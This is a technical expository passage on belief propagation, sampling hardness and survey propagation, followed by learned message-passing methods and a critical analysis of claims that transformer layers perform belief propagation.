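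Ruozzi (2012) proved in *The Bethe Partition Function of Log-supermodular Graphical Models* that the Bethe value never exceeds the true Z in attractive binary models. The proof uses a theorem by Pascal Vontobel that expresses the Bethe value through larger graphs, made by copying the model several times and rewiring links between the copies. In attractive models, rewiring never increases Z. For example, two separate triangles with links of weight 3 and no traps have a joint Z of 72² = 5,184, but rewiring them into a single loop of six reduces it to 4,160. With repulsive links, the Bethe value can exceed Z. A triangle whose links give weight 3 to disagreement has Z = 56 and a Bethe value of 64.

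Other samplers handle attractive models well by not using local moves. In 1990 Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair found a Markov chain that approximates Z for these models in polynomial time, on any graph and at any coupling strength, if all the evidence favors the same value. The chain moves between sets of links instead of between assignments.

Robert Swendsen and Jian-Sheng Wang's 1987 method redraws whole clusters at once. It keeps each link whose ends agree with probability 1 − 1/w, drops all other links, and gives each connected cluster a common new value. On the triangle with weight 99 and a trap, the three fields form a single cluster 99.94% of the time, and that cluster becomes plus with probability 0.8. One step nearly reproduces the target distribution, while single-site sampling needs thousands of sweeps to switch once between all plus and all minus. Heng Guo and Jerrum later proved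 that the method mixes in polynomial time on every graph when there is no evidence.

### Repulsive links: a choice that no neighbourhood contains

Attractive models have phases but remain tractable, because the best assignment is obviously the one where every variable agrees. With repulsive links, the phases of different parts of a graph can conflict. Sly (2010), in *Computational Transition at the Uniqueness Threshold*, used such conflicts to prove hardness for the hard-core model just above λc.

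The building block is a large random graph whose variables are split into two sides, with links only between the sides. Above the threshold, one side has many more variables that are in than the other, and each side is about equally likely to be the fuller one. Given which side is fuller, variables far apart are nearly independent. The whole block therefore behaves like one binary variable, called its phase.

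Sly places a copy of this block at every node of another network and adds links between the corresponding sides of neighbouring blocks. With d = 3 and λ = 6, a variable with room for an extra link is in with probability 0.79 on the fuller side and 0.21 on the other. Suppose one extra link joins the left sides of two blocks and another joins their right sides. The probability that neither link joins two variables that are both in is 0.36 if the blocks have the same phase and 0.69 if they have opposite phases. With ten such pairs of links, opposite phases are nearly 700 times as likely as matching ones.

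The heaviest pattern of phases therefore puts as many pairs of neighbouring blocks as possible in opposite phases. Finding it means solving MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them, which is NP-hard even to approximate closely. Anyone who could approximate Z could work out the size of the best cut.

Whether a block should switch phase depends on how the whole network is wired, but a redraw inside the block uses the values of no more than three neighbours. Those values already reflect the block's current phase, so the new value nearly always fits that phase. To change the phase, the sampler must pass through evenly balanced assignments, whose total probability is exponentially small. With a little damping, belief propagation on a single block settles on beliefs of 0.746 for one side and 0.054 for the other, although both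 sides have true marginals of about 0.40.

The proof shows that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm, including these two, can approximate Z to any chosen accuracy. Sly and Sun (2012), in *The computational hardness of counting in two-spin models on d-regular graphs*, extended this to every λ above the threshold and to repulsive binary models in general. They also showed that it is hard even to get within a factor of e^(cn) for some constant c > 0. For approximately counting independent sets, Weitz's algorithm works at degree 5, but the problem is hard at degree 6.

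### Just above the threshold

*Rapid Mixing at the Uniqueness Threshold* (2024) showed that Gibbs sampling still mixes in polynomial time at the critical point itself. For d = 3, *Fine-Grained Complexity Across the Computational Phase Transition* (Ju, Liu and Yin, 2026) improved the bound there from about n^8 redraws to about n^3. The same paper found that just beyond the critical point, at λ = (1 + δ)λc with small δ, the worst-case mixing time is exponential in nδ²/d, up to a constant in the exponent and polynomial factors. It stays polynomial only while δ is at most of the order of √(d·ln n/n), which shrinks as the model grows.

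Redrawing larger blocks does not help much. On some graphs, every Markov chain that changes fewer than a certain fraction of nδ²/d variables per step also takes exponential time. Ju and colleagues proved that a substantially faster algorithm of any kind would speed up solving satisfiability problems. For example, a polynomial-time sampler at δ of about ln n/√n would solve formulas of length s in roughly e^√s steps.

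These results don't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now known to be false. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) builds on the algorithm that refuted it, which solves formulas with n variables and a proportional number of three-variable clauses in time 2^(O(n/√log n)). Kwisthout and colleagues' theorem on the necessity of low treewidth assumed the hypothesis, so it no longer rules anything out. Sly's result assumes only NP ≠ RP.

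### Random satisfiability and survey propagation

Hardness theorems concern the worst graphs, and a change of variables can sometimes make a local method work on typical ones. The best-known case is random satisfiability with three variables per clause. Physicists calculate that the limit of solvability is about 4.27 clauses per variable. They predict that between about 3.9 and this limit, the solutions split into a huge number of clusters, far apart from one another.

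Belief propagation often stops converging around there. A variable may be true in half of the clusters and false in the rest, and a belief of 0.5 doesn't show which values occur together. A single-site sampler has the opposite problem of staying near whichever cluster it reaches.

Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced survey propagation in 2002 to pass messages about clusters of solutions instead of individual solutions. In each cluster a variable is forced to be true, forced to be false, or free. The message from a clause to a variable estimates the fraction of clusters in which the clause forces that variable's value. This happens when the clause's other two variables are both forced to values that don't satisfy it. If each of them is forced that way in 40% of clusters, the message is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

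The program fixes the variable with the strongest bias, simplifies the formula and repeats. Once all the messages drop to zero, it passes the remaining formula to an ordinary local search. This method solved formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables at about 4.2 clauses per variable. Elitza Maneva, Elchanan Mossel and Martin Wainwright later showed that the messages are ordinary belief propagation on an enlarged model, in which variables can take a third value, "free". The updates are as local as before, but no one has proved why they work so close to the limit, and the method cannot show that a formula has no solution.

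| Regime | Belief propagation | Single-site Gibbs sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No loops | Exact after two sweeps | Right in the limit, slower with stronger links |
| Weak links, short loops | Converges, with somewhat wrong beliefs | Fast, and right in the limit |
| Below the threshold, high degree, no short loops | Fast and accurate (Efthymiou and colleagues) | Fast (Efthymiou and colleagues) |
| Strong attractive links, evidence on one side | Best Bethe value quickly from the right start, but marginals may describe one phase (Koehler) | Can take exponential time |
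| Repulsive links above the threshold, worst-case graphs | Must fail unless NP = RP (Sly and Sun) | Must fail unless NP = RP (Sly and Sun) |
| Random satisfiability near its limit | Often fails to converge, but survey propagation finds solutions in practice | Stays near one cluster |

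## Learning the messages from data

Survey propagation solved hard random formulas because physicists redesigned the messages by hand. The messages can also be learned by training the update rule on graphical models with known answers until its beliefs match those answers.

Unrolling makes belief propagation trainable by fixing the number of rounds, say at ten, and treating each round as a layer of a neural network. Each layer computes new messages from the previous round's using sums, products and smooth functions, so one can add adjustable parameters to the layers and use backpropagation to find how each one affects the error of the final beliefs.

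In the triangle of fields, x1's belief after two rounds is exactly 0.80, but x2 and x3 are at 0.715 instead of 0.70. Multiplying the log-odds that x2 and x3 receive in the last step by 0.92 gives exactly 0.70. However, the right multiplier depends on the trap. For a very weak trap it is about 0.89. For a trap that is never wrong it is 1, and using 0.92 would give 0.815 instead of the correct 0.833. A trained correction is usually a compromise between the values that suit the different models in the training set.

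### Marginals that no factors can produce

Adjusting the weights in the factors, even to values that are wrong for the true model, cannot always cancel belief propagation's error. Pitkow, Ahmadian and Miller (2011) proved in *Learning unbelievable marginal probabilities* that for some marginals, no weights make the algorithm give the correct result.

Their example has four variables, all linked to one another. If agreement has weight 2, each variable is plus with probability 0.5 and each linked pair agrees with probability 7/9. Belief propagation gives each variable the correct probability, but its belief that a pair agrees is only 2/3, the value the link would give by itself. Raising this belief to 7/9 requires a link weight of 3.5, which makes the flat messages unstable because (k − 1)·|c| is 2 × 5/9 = 1.11, which is above 1. Any small lean then grows by about 11% per round, and every variable's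 belief ends at 8/9 or 1/9. The flat messages are stable only up to a weight of 3, so belief propagation can match pairs that agree at most 3/4 of the time.

The general argument uses the Bethe free energy. The factors affect it only through the average log-weight, which is linear in the beliefs, so changing the factors changes the slope of the free energy but not its curvature. If the free energy curves downwards in some direction at the target marginals, no choice of factors can create a minimum there. By Heskes's theorem, belief propagation then has no stable fixed point there.

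Marginals that belief propagation cannot reach are common. Pitkow and colleagues generated random models of eight variables, all linked, and found that most had unreachable marginals once the typical link favoured one outcome by about 1.6 to 1. As *What Cannot be Learned with Bethe Approximations* (2012) describes, one can therefore fit the factors by maximum likelihood with the Bethe approximation, run belief propagation on the result, and fail to recover the frequencies in the training data.

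Pitkow and colleagues also found a way to match unreachable targets. During learning, the factors never settle for such a target, but if they keep moving around a stable average, the beliefs averaged over time equal the target exactly. On 370 unreachable targets, averaging beliefs over many settings of the factors came far closer to the target than any single setting did. This requires running belief propagation several times for each query.

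### Weighted messages in decoders

The impossibility result covers the plain sum-product updates, so weighting individual messages can get around it. Nachmani, Be'ery and Burshtein (2016), in *Learning to Decode Linear Codes Using Deep Learning*, did this for BCH codes, a family of short codes that belief propagation decodes poorly because each check involves many bits, which creates short loops.

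Let l(v) be the log-odds that bit v is 0 according to the received signal. One round of the trained decoder is then

x(v→c) = l(v) + Σ over checks c′ ≠ c of w(c′, v, c)·x(c′→v)

x(c→v) = 2·artanh(product over bits v′ ≠ v of tanh(x(v′→c)/2))

The weights w are the only addition. Both updates keep the exclusion rule, and setting every weight to 1 recovers the ordinary decoder, so with the best weights the decoder can't do worse than plain belief propagation. A weight below 1 weakens messages from a check that lies on many short loops, as the multiplier of 0.92 did in the triangle.

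A code with 45 data bits has 2^45 codewords, far too many to train on. Nachmani and colleagues trained on only noisy copies of the all-zeros codeword. This is enough because the weighted updates treat 0 and 1 symmetrically, so the error rate is the same for every codeword.

With five unrolled rounds, the decoder gained up to 0.9 decibels, so it reached the same error rate with up to about 19% less signal power. On one 63-bit code, its five rounds matched 50 rounds of the plain algorithm. The weights for the last round ranged from −0.8 to 2.2, so training did more than weaken unreliable messages. The negative weights have no obvious probabilistic meaning. On the larger codes, the decoder still fell significantly short of the best possible one.

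Nachmani, Marciano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Methods for Improved Decoding of Linear Codes*, reused the same weights in every round, which requires far fewer parameters. Their decoder gained up to 1.3 and 1.5 decibels over plain belief propagation on two 63-bit codes. When they described the same codes by checks with fewer short loops, the gains fell to 0.6 and 1.0 decibels, as expected if the weights mainly compensate for loops. They also trained a decoder whose only adjustable number was its damping factor, the share of the old message kept in each update. Training set this share to about 0.86, and the gain was similar to that of some decoders with a weight for every edge.

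### Predictors instead of factors

Weighted decoders still start from a known code. In computer vision nobody knows the right factors, so the usual practice was to learn them and then run approximate inference. Ross, Munoz and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Message-Passing Inference Machines for Structured Prediction*, questioned this indirect way of optimising inference.

A message from a variable to a factor can be read as a prediction of the variable's value from local observations and the other neighbours' messages. Ross and colleagues therefore trained a logistic regression classifier to predict the message from those inputs. Their inference machine has no factors or normalizing constant Z, and its computations need not correspond to any joint distribution.

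Training the predictor takes some care because each round's inputs depend on the predictions of earlier rounds. For parallel updates, they trained one predictor per round. The first learned to output the correct label from flat messages. They then ran each predictor on the training graphs to produce the messages that the next one learned from. If the loss function is convex and the predictors' average loss is ε, averaging each variable's outputs over all rounds gives an expected loss of at most ε. For sequential updates, they trained a single predictor by repeatedly running it, adding the inputs it met to the training set, and refitting it.

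In one test, the models labelled 1.6 million points from laser scans of outdoor scenes as building, ground, trunk or pole, vegetation, or wire. The best inference machines labelled 98.1% of points correctly, compared with 97.5% for a factor model trained with loopy belief propagation and 98.5% for a factor model trained by a different method. At estimating the orientation of surfaces in photographs, the best inference machine was 64.7% accurate and the model trained with belief propagation was 61.3% accurate. Backpropagation through the whole sequence worked badly when the weights started at zero, but it slightly improved a machine that had already learned to predict the correct label at every step.

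An inference machine without the exclusion rule did as well on the laser scans and slightly worse on the photographs (63.8%). But it also used a different update schedule and training procedure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Deeply Learning the Messages in Message Passing Inference*, later used convolutional networks to estimate messages for labelling images, again without learning or evaluating any factors.

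### Graph neural networks

In a graph neural network, training also determines what the messages contain. Each variable i has a vector h(i), and small trained networks M, U and R replace the steps of belief propagation. The table compares the sum-product updates for binary variables with the version in *Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models by Graph Neural Networks* (Yoon, Liao and colleagues, 2018).

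| Step | Sum-product in log-odds | Graph neural network |
|---|---|---|
| State | One number for each direction of a link | A vector h(i) for each variable |
| Message from i to j | 2·artanh(c·tanh(L/2)), where L leaves out what j sent | M(h(i), h(j), the link and the evidence) |
| Combination at j | Sum of the messages and j's evidence | Sum of the messages |
| New state | The sum, minus each receiver's message | U(h(j), sum) |
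| Answer | The full sum, converted to a probability | R(h(j)) |

The network is still local, and it uses the same M, U and R at every variable, so it can run on a graph of any size. Because it sums the messages, the order of the neighbours doesn't affect the result. But the intermediate values, the entries of h(i), are no longer probabilities or log-odds, and only R converts them into one. The network also drops the exclusion rule. M takes the receiver's state as input, so training could produce an M that subtracts what the receiver sent, but this isn't guaranteed.

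Yoon and colleagues trained such networks on 1,300 models, each with nine binary variables. The models covered 13 kinds of graph, from trees to fully connected graphs. Link strengths were random, and a typical link favoured agreement or disagreement between its two variables by about 7 to 1. The networks ran for ten rounds with vectors of five numbers, and learned to match exact marginals found by enumeration.

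On new models of the same size, the networks were nearly exact on trees and lost accuracy more slowly than belief propagation as loops were added. On many loopy graphs of 16 variables, their error was less than a tenth of belief propagation's. Belief propagation was still more accurate on graphs with a single loop, where its errors tend to be mild. Both methods became less accurate on larger and denser graphs. Yoon and colleagues also tried a network that kept a separate vector for each message and followed the exclusion rule, but it did no better overall than the simpler version.

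Sixteen variables is a small test of generalisation. Fei and Pitkow (2021), in *Generalization of graph network inferences in higher-order graphical models*, trained a graph network on models with ten variables and tested it on models with up to 50. They used Gaussian models because their exact variances are easy to compute. At ten variables, the network's mean squared error was about 30 times smaller than belief propagation's, and it stayed smaller up to 30 variables. This comparison excluded the graphs on which belief propagation didn't converge, which were more than a quarter of the total. On trees, where belief propagation is exact, the network had a small error.

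When Fei and Pitkow trained the network with a fixed number of rounds, its state often reached the right answer and then moved past it. They pushed training towards a stable state by reading out the answer after a random number of rounds, between 30 and 50. The resulting network outperformed one with ten separate layers and almost ten times as many parameters.

### Keeping part of the algorithm

Some designs restrict what training can change, so that part of the theory survives. Kuck, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Belief Propagation Neural Networks*, replaced only the damping step. Where damping keeps a fixed share of each old message, their layer passes the differences between old and newly computed messages through a trained function H:

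new message = computed message + H(old message − computed message)

Suppose that zero is the only value that H leaves unchanged. At a fixed point of belief propagation, all the differences are zero, so the layer changes nothing. Conversely, if the layer changes nothing, H leaves each difference unchanged, so every difference is zero and the messages are a fixed point of belief propagation. The layer therefore has the same fixed points as belief propagation for any such H that training produces. It is exact on trees, and Ruozzi's result that the Bethe value never exceeds the true Z on attractive binary models also applies to it.

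Training can still affect which fixed point the messages reach and how fast. On 50 attractive 10 × 10 grids, the trained layer always converged, while the standard algorithm failed on six within 200 rounds. On the other 44, the typical error in ln Z was 0.97 for the trained layer and 7.20 for the standard algorithm. But a layer with the same fixed points as the standard algorithm has the same limitations. In the triangle of fields, it can only settle at 0.847 for x1, and it still cannot reach the marginals that Pitkow and colleagues proved unreachable.

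Kuck and colleagues got around this by relaxing the design. In their version, trained functions act directly on the messages, and another trained part estimates ln Z from the beliefs of every round. They used it for the cleanest test of the exclusion rule, on networks of 15 to 20 nodes divided into two communities. Removing only that rule raised the typical error in ln Z from 5.6 to 8.4, compared with 7.9 for an ordinary graph neural network and 11.1 for belief propagation. The validation examples came from only four random networks, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

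*Neural Enhanced Belief Propagation on Factor Graphs* (2020), by Satorras and Welling, keeps the whole belief propagation algorithm and runs a graph neural network alongside it to refine its messages. The network's messages need not follow the sum-product form, and training need not backpropagate through the belief propagation steps. Satorras and Welling used this method to decode Gallager's codes.

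*Equivariant Neural Belief Propagation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) applies belief propagation to variables that are positions in space, such as those of atoms or robots. Variables combine messages by multiplication, with the exclusion rule, as in the standard algorithm. A network replaces only the step from factor to variable, which would otherwise require an integral that usually has no closed-form solution. Each message is a mixture of up to four Gaussians. Rotating the input rotates the output by the same amount.

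The mixtures matter because a robot may be able to pass an obstacle on either side, and a single Gaussian would put its mean between the two paths. With 20 robots in three dimensions, the collision rate was 5.8% with four Gaussians per message, 38.6% with one, and 45.2% for a graph network that predicted positions directly. On a benchmark of small molecules, the method found 98.9% of the known shapes, with an average error of 0.09 ångströms, in 1.25 seconds per molecule. The best diffusion model in the comparison found 95.4% in 170 seconds.

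Cheng and colleagues also report that plain belief propagation diverged with 15 or more robots while their method converged. But the plain version ran without damping. On the 20-robot task, their own method never converged without damping and always converged with an even mix of old and new messages.

### What replaces the guarantees

Belief propagation is exact on trees, and its fixed points are linked to the Bethe free energy. A freely trained network loses both properties. For many trained networks, the evidence of accuracy is low error on held-out examples. Ross and colleagues' bound is stronger evidence, but it applies only to inputs like those in training and depends on how well the predictors fit them.

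Model counting, or counting a formula's solutions, shows the trade-off between speed and guarantees. On one family of formulas, Kuck and colleagues' network took under a second per formula and typically came within a factor of about 1.35 of the true count. The established counter ApproxMC3 was thousands of times slower than the network running on a graphics processor, and it ran out of time on 12 of 105 formulas. But its estimates are guaranteed to be within a stated factor of the true count with high probability, and the network's are not.

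Held-out tests also need correct answers, which come from the older methods. Yoon and colleagues computed them by enumeration, and Kuck and colleagues used the junction tree algorithm on their grids. For continuous models with three-way factors, Fei and Pitkow estimated the answers by sampling. They redrew a model's parameters until R-hat fell below 1.2, which excludes models on which the sampler converges poorly. For the runs to converge at 20 variables, they had to halve the interaction strength. How well such networks do on models that the older methods can't handle is therefore largely unmeasured.

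Dagum and Luby's theorem still applies, because a network with a fixed number of rounds runs in polynomial time. A fixed number of rounds also limits how far evidence can travel. In a chain with links of weight 99, a trap in the first field moves the probability of plus in the twelfth field to 0.74. A ten-round network cannot take the trap into account there, because the twelfth field is eleven links away. Running more rounds solves this only if the network was trained to use them, and backpropagation through many rounds takes a lot of memory. Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, use less memory by backpropagating through only the last part of the run.

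## A transformer layer as a round of belief propagation

Graph neural networks resemble belief propagation by design. The transformer, the network behind nearly all current language models, was invented for machine translation, but each of its layers also works much like a round of belief propagation. The layer first collects information from other positions in the input, then updates each position separately. Even if some weights would make a transformer carry out belief propagation, training may never find them. A transformer that learns belief propagation from data with a known graphical model may still learn something else from text.

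### Attention and the feed-forward step

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which for text are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector for each position. Each layer changes these vectors in two steps.

The first step is attention. Multiplying a position's vector by three trained matrices gives a query q, a key k and a value v. Position i then adds to its own vector the sum

Σ over j of A(i, j)·v(j), where A(i, j) = e^(q(i)·k(j)/√d) / Σ over j′ of e^(q(i)·k(j′)/√d)

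and d is the length of the query. The weights A(i, j) are positive and add up to 1, so attention takes an average. If the exponents for three positions are 2, 0 and 0, the first position gets a weight of 0.79. If they are 10, 0 and 0, it gets 0.9999, and attention practically copies one value. Most layers have several heads, which do this in parallel with their own matrices.

In the second step, a small feed-forward network processes each position's vector separately and adds its output to that vector. The table compares the two steps with sum-product.

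| | Belief propagation | Transformer layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Fixed by the factors | Set by A, which depends on the input and differs between layers |
| What a neighbour sends | A message that leaves out what the receiver sent | One value vector per head, the same for all receivers |
| Combination | Product of messages, or sum of log-odds | Weighted average |
| Update | Fixed by the sum-product formulas | Trained feed-forward network |

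Averaging neighbours' beliefs loses evidence. If two neighbours each send odds of 4 to 1, belief propagation multiplies them to get 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, whereas averaging the two probabilities gives only 0.80. A layer can avoid this by using a separate attention head for each neighbour. It can also average the log-odds and multiply the result by the number of neighbours, if the feed-forward network can determine that number.

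A position provides the same value to every receiver, so attention cannot apply the exclusion rule to individual messages. The receiver would have to remove its own contribution afterwards, as in Pearl's scheme.

*Neural expectation-maximization and meta-models* (2026) interprets attention as max-product on continuous variables, which gives averaging a natural role. Each position stores the value that maximises its belief. If every message is approximated by a Gaussian around its peak, the new maximiser is the average of the messages' peaks, weighted by their precisions (inverse variances). For example, messages that peak at 0 and 4 with precisions 1 and 3 give 3. The weights are 1/4 and 3/4, which sum to 1 as attention weights do. The average does not include the total precision, 4, which measures confidence in the belief, so later layers can use it only if the network stores it separately.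 In this interpretation, the layers infer the structure of the graph while they pass messages on it. The results on convergence and the Bethe free energy assume a fixed graph, so they do not carry over directly.

### Coppola's constructed weights

*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) makes a much stronger claim. It states several theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof but accepts the axioms without proof. One of the theorems concerns weights that Coppola set by hand.

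Each node of the graph becomes one token with eight numbers, which include its belief, its index, the index of a neighbour and the four entries of a factor table. One attention head looks for the token whose index matches the first neighbour's and copies that neighbour's belief into an empty slot. A second head does the same for the other neighbour. With large enough scores, each head puts practically all its weight on one token, so nothing gets averaged. The feed-forward network then computes

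new belief = σ(logit(m0) + logit(m1))

where m0 and m1 are the two copied beliefs, logit(m) is the log-odds of m, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. Nodes with more neighbours need extra nodes that combine beliefs in pairs, so k inputs take about log2 k layers, but two heads per layer always suffice.

According to the theorem, a transformer with these weights reproduces this procedure exactly on any pairwise graph, with or without loops. The Lean code does not fully prove this, because it assumes as an axiom that the feed-forward network computes the formula above. Even if the theorem holds, the procedure is only part of sum-product. The formula is correct for two independent pieces of evidence about the same variable, but it uses the neighbours' beliefs without passing them through the factor that links the variables, even though the token contains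 the factor's entries. In the chain of fields, x1 has a belief of 0.80 and x3 starts at 0.50, so the formula gives x2 a belief of 0.80. The correct value is 0.65, because the link halves the shift from 0.50.

Coppola's own example shows the same gap. Jack likes Jill with probability 0.8, Jill likes Jack with probability 0.4, and a third node represents whether they date. The formula gives a probability of 0.73 that they date. If dating requires both to like each other, and their feelings are independent, the probability that both do is only 0.32.

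The gather step does not apply the exclusion rule either, since each node copies its neighbours' entire current beliefs. Even with the correct link formula, each of two linked nodes would get its own evidence back from the other, which raised the first field's probability from 0.80 to 0.865 in the chain example. The problem disappears if every node reads only the nodes it depends on, as the dating example suggests, because no evidence travels back. But then evidence about a conclusion never reaches its premises, so a one-way pass could not lower the first field's probability from 0.80 to 0.71 when the farmer found no pest in the third.

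In the paper's best-known corollary, Coppola argues that a transformer with these weights cannot hallucinate on a tree-structured knowledge base, because belief propagation is exact on trees. He defines hallucination as any belief that differs from the true marginal. In the Lean code, this corollary is another axiom. The classical result about trees relies on the link factors and the exclusion rule, so it supports the corollary only where the simplified procedure gives the same answers as sum-product, for example when all the evidence flows one way and reaches each node as independent messages about that node.

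The uniqueness theorem derives the weights from the requirement that the answers be exact. Suppose an update of the form σ(w0·logit(m0) + w1·logit(m1) + b) must correctly combine two independent pieces of evidence for all inputs. When both inputs are 0.5, the output must be 0.5, so b = 0. When only m1 is 0.5, the output must equal m0, so w0 = 1, and the same argument gives w1 = 1. Coppola states a matching result for attention, whose weights must pick out the neighbour by its index. The theorem assumes exact answers and this form of update. A trained network makes small errors and usually has a different activation function, so the theorem does not determine its weights.

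### A theorem that covers every set of weights

Coppola's most general theorem is that every transformer with sigmoid units, whatever its weights, performs one round of weighted belief propagation per layer on an "implicit factor graph". The graph has a variable for each position and an edge wherever one position attends to another, and its factors are the weights w0, w1 and b of the feed-forward step. Coppola calls the proof "definitional" because the graph is constructed so that a layer's computation is identical to a round of belief propagation.

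A definitional proof can still be useful if it connects two things that people had thought of separately, and Coppola defends the theorem on this ground. But the theorem also holds for random weights, so it cannot be used to distinguish a network that draws correct conclusions from one that produces noise. To learn something about a particular network, one would have to show that its implicit graph matches the structure of the problem.

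Several features of the implicit graph also set it apart from an ordinary factor graph.

- Weights above 1 have no counterpart in a two-variable factor. A link multiplies small log-odds by c, which is always below 1. With w0 = 2, a neighbour's belief of 0.60 turns into 0.69.
- Weights below 1 only approximate a link. With links of weight 3, w0 would have to be 0.447 to turn 0.80 into 0.65, but nearly 0.5 for very weak evidence. For a neighbour that is certain, the link allows at most 0.75, while the weighted formula gives 1 for any positive w0.
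- A factor sends messages both ways through one table, but attention from i to j says nothing about attention from j to i. In most language models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.
- The attention pattern depends on the input and differs between layers, so twelve layers generally amount to one round on each of twelve graphs. Repeated rounds on one graph would at least require the same weights in every layer, as in a looped transformer.

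Coppola says that the exact proof also requires sigmoid units. Most transformers instead use ReLU units, which output the larger of 0 and their input, or smooth variants of them, and Coppola calls these merely compatible. The update also needs the log-odds of beliefs that the network stores as probabilities. An ordinary feed-forward step starts with a weighted sum of its inputs, which does not give log-odds, so the theorem describes a layer with this conversion built in.

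### What Coppola tested

Coppola also trained a transformer to see whether gradient descent would find such a solution. The network had two layers, two heads and about 5,000 parameters. Coppola generated 20,000 random factor graphs, each with two variables and one factor between them, and drew the factor's entries uniformly between 0.05 and 1. On the 2,000 graphs held out for validation, the network's average error in the marginals was 0.00075. For one of these graphs, the exact marginals were 0.7349 and 0.4366, and the network gave 0.7338 and 0.4346.

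This is accurate, but the task is very small. The marginal of a variable is the sum of two entries in the table divided by the sum of all four. With a single factor there are never two messages to combine, so the test does not involve the exclusion rule or the update formula that the theorems are about. The network also used ReLU units, and Coppola accepts that its internal values may differ from those of belief propagation.

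Coppola tested loops by running ordinary belief propagation, without a transformer, on five kinds of graph with three to six variables and one or two loops, using 100 random models of each kind. It converged in all 500 cases, with average errors between 0.0004 and 0.0036. The errors for the triangle of fields are larger, at 0.047 and 0.031, but its links are stronger. The tests drew entries between 0.1 and 1, so a typical link favours one pairing over the other by less than 2 to 1. Evidence that goes round a triangle of such links returns with about 2% of its strength, compared with 12.5% for links of weight 3. The tests therefore add little to what earlier work had shown about weak links.

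### Networks trained on data from a tree

In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) tested trained networks more thoroughly, on data for which belief propagation gives the exact answer. They generated sequences from a binary tree with four levels below the root. The root holds one of four symbols, and a fixed table gives the probability of each pair of symbols that a parent can pass to its two children. The network saw only the 16 leaves. It had to name the root's symbol in one task and fill in one hidden leaf in the other.

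The team could also cut the tree's upper levels. With a filter setting of k, the symbols at level k depend directly on the root and are independent of one another given the root, while the levels below keep their usual structure. At k = 0 the data have the complete hierarchy, and at k = 4 the leaves are independent given the root. Each setting has its own version of belief propagation, which is exact for data generated with that setting and wrong for the others.

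The transformers had four layers with one head each. With enough training data, they matched the accuracy of belief propagation on both tasks, and their probabilities were close to the exact marginals, although they were trained only on single correct symbols and never on marginals. This is unsurprising for naming the root at k = 0, because the leaves determine the root and the correct probability is always 0 or 1. With filtered data or a hidden leaf, the answer is uncertain, so the network had to infer how probable each symbol was.

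Testing the networks on a different kind of data from their training data gave more specific evidence. A network trained on filtered sequences and tested on complete ones had the same accuracy as belief propagation with the filtered model's factors, although a better answer was available. Likewise, networks trained on complete sequences and tested on filtered ones had the same accuracy as belief propagation with the complete model's factors. On sequences of uniformly random symbols, very unlike the training data, the networks' probabilities still correlated strongly with those of belief propagation but were more scattered. Repeating an algorithm's errors on unfamiliar data is much better evidence that a network has learned the same function than getting the right answers, which might only show that it has learned the task well.

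The network also learned correlations between nearby leaves before those between distant ones. Early in training, its predictions were closest to belief propagation with all the levels filtered out. They then moved towards the versions that kept more and more of the hierarchy.

### What happens inside the tree network

Garnier-Brun and colleagues first looked for signs of belief propagation inside the network by averaging its attention patterns over 10,000 sequences. In networks trained to fill in hidden leaves, early layers attended mainly to adjacent leaves and later layers to larger blocks, the same order in which belief propagation would combine them going up the tree. With filtered data, the blocks were only as large as the part of the tree that remained.

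They then froze the network and trained small readout networks to predict a leaf's ancestors from its vector after each layer. After one layer, the readout recovered the leaf's parent but did much worse on higher ancestors, and each further layer let it recover about one more level. Because a readout can sometimes learn a task by itself instead of finding information in the vector, they also trained readouts on only the first and last positions and tested them on all 16. Accuracy fell somewhat, but readouts from successive layers still recovered the levels in order.

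Belief propagation sends messages up the four levels and then down again, which takes eight layers at one step per layer. To show that four layers can suffice for this task, Garnier-Brun and colleagues worked out a set of weights by hand. At layer m, each leaf attends to the leaves on the other side of its ancestor m levels up. These groups contain one, two, four and eight leaves, which together are all 15 other leaves, so each group's evidence enters once. The attention scores keep a leaf from attending to leaves on its own side of that ancestor, which serves the same purpose as the exclusion rule.

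In this construction, all the leaves in a group hold copies of the same message, so their average is that message, apart from any distortion from the hidden leaf. The feed-forward network then combines the messages from the two sides using the sum-product formula.

To avoid the downward pass, each leaf also keeps a 4 × 4 table that links its own possible symbols to those of its ancestor at the current level. Every layer extends the table by one level, and after the last layer the network sums out the root. This needs more memory than ordinary belief propagation, but 28 numbers per position are enough, and the trained networks had 128.

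The construction proves that a transformer of this size can carry out exact inference on the tree, with real factors and an approximation only in the feed-forward step. The researchers do not claim that their trained networks work this way. The networks' attention patterns and readouts are consistent with the construction, but other computations might produce similar ones. Three-layer networks also learned to name the root nearly as efficiently as four-layer ones, so learning the task does not require one layer per level of the tree.

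### Adding evidence where belief propagation multiplies it

The trained transformer whose internal steps researchers have worked out in most detail does something slightly different from belief propagation. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers to predict the next token emitted by a hidden Markov model with three hidden states and three tokens, one for each state. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the token for the state it is now in with probability α, and one of the other two otherwise.

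The optimal predictor is the forward pass of belief propagation, which updates a distribution over the hidden state one token at a time. An earlier paper, *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), found that a linear map can recover this distribution from a trained transformer's vectors. But a single attention layer reads all the past tokens at once, so it cannot do these updates one at a time.

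Piotrowski and colleagues found that attention instead gives each past token its own correction:

estimate = prior + Σ over past tokens of (distribution of the current state given that token alone − prior)

Each step of the process multiplies a token's correction by 1 − 3x, just as each link of weight 3 halves a shift in the chain of fields. With x = 0.15, the factor is 0.55. The attention weights decayed with distance at this rate and depended little on which tokens were present. The value vectors pointed towards the corners of a triangle, one for each hidden state, as the formula predicts.

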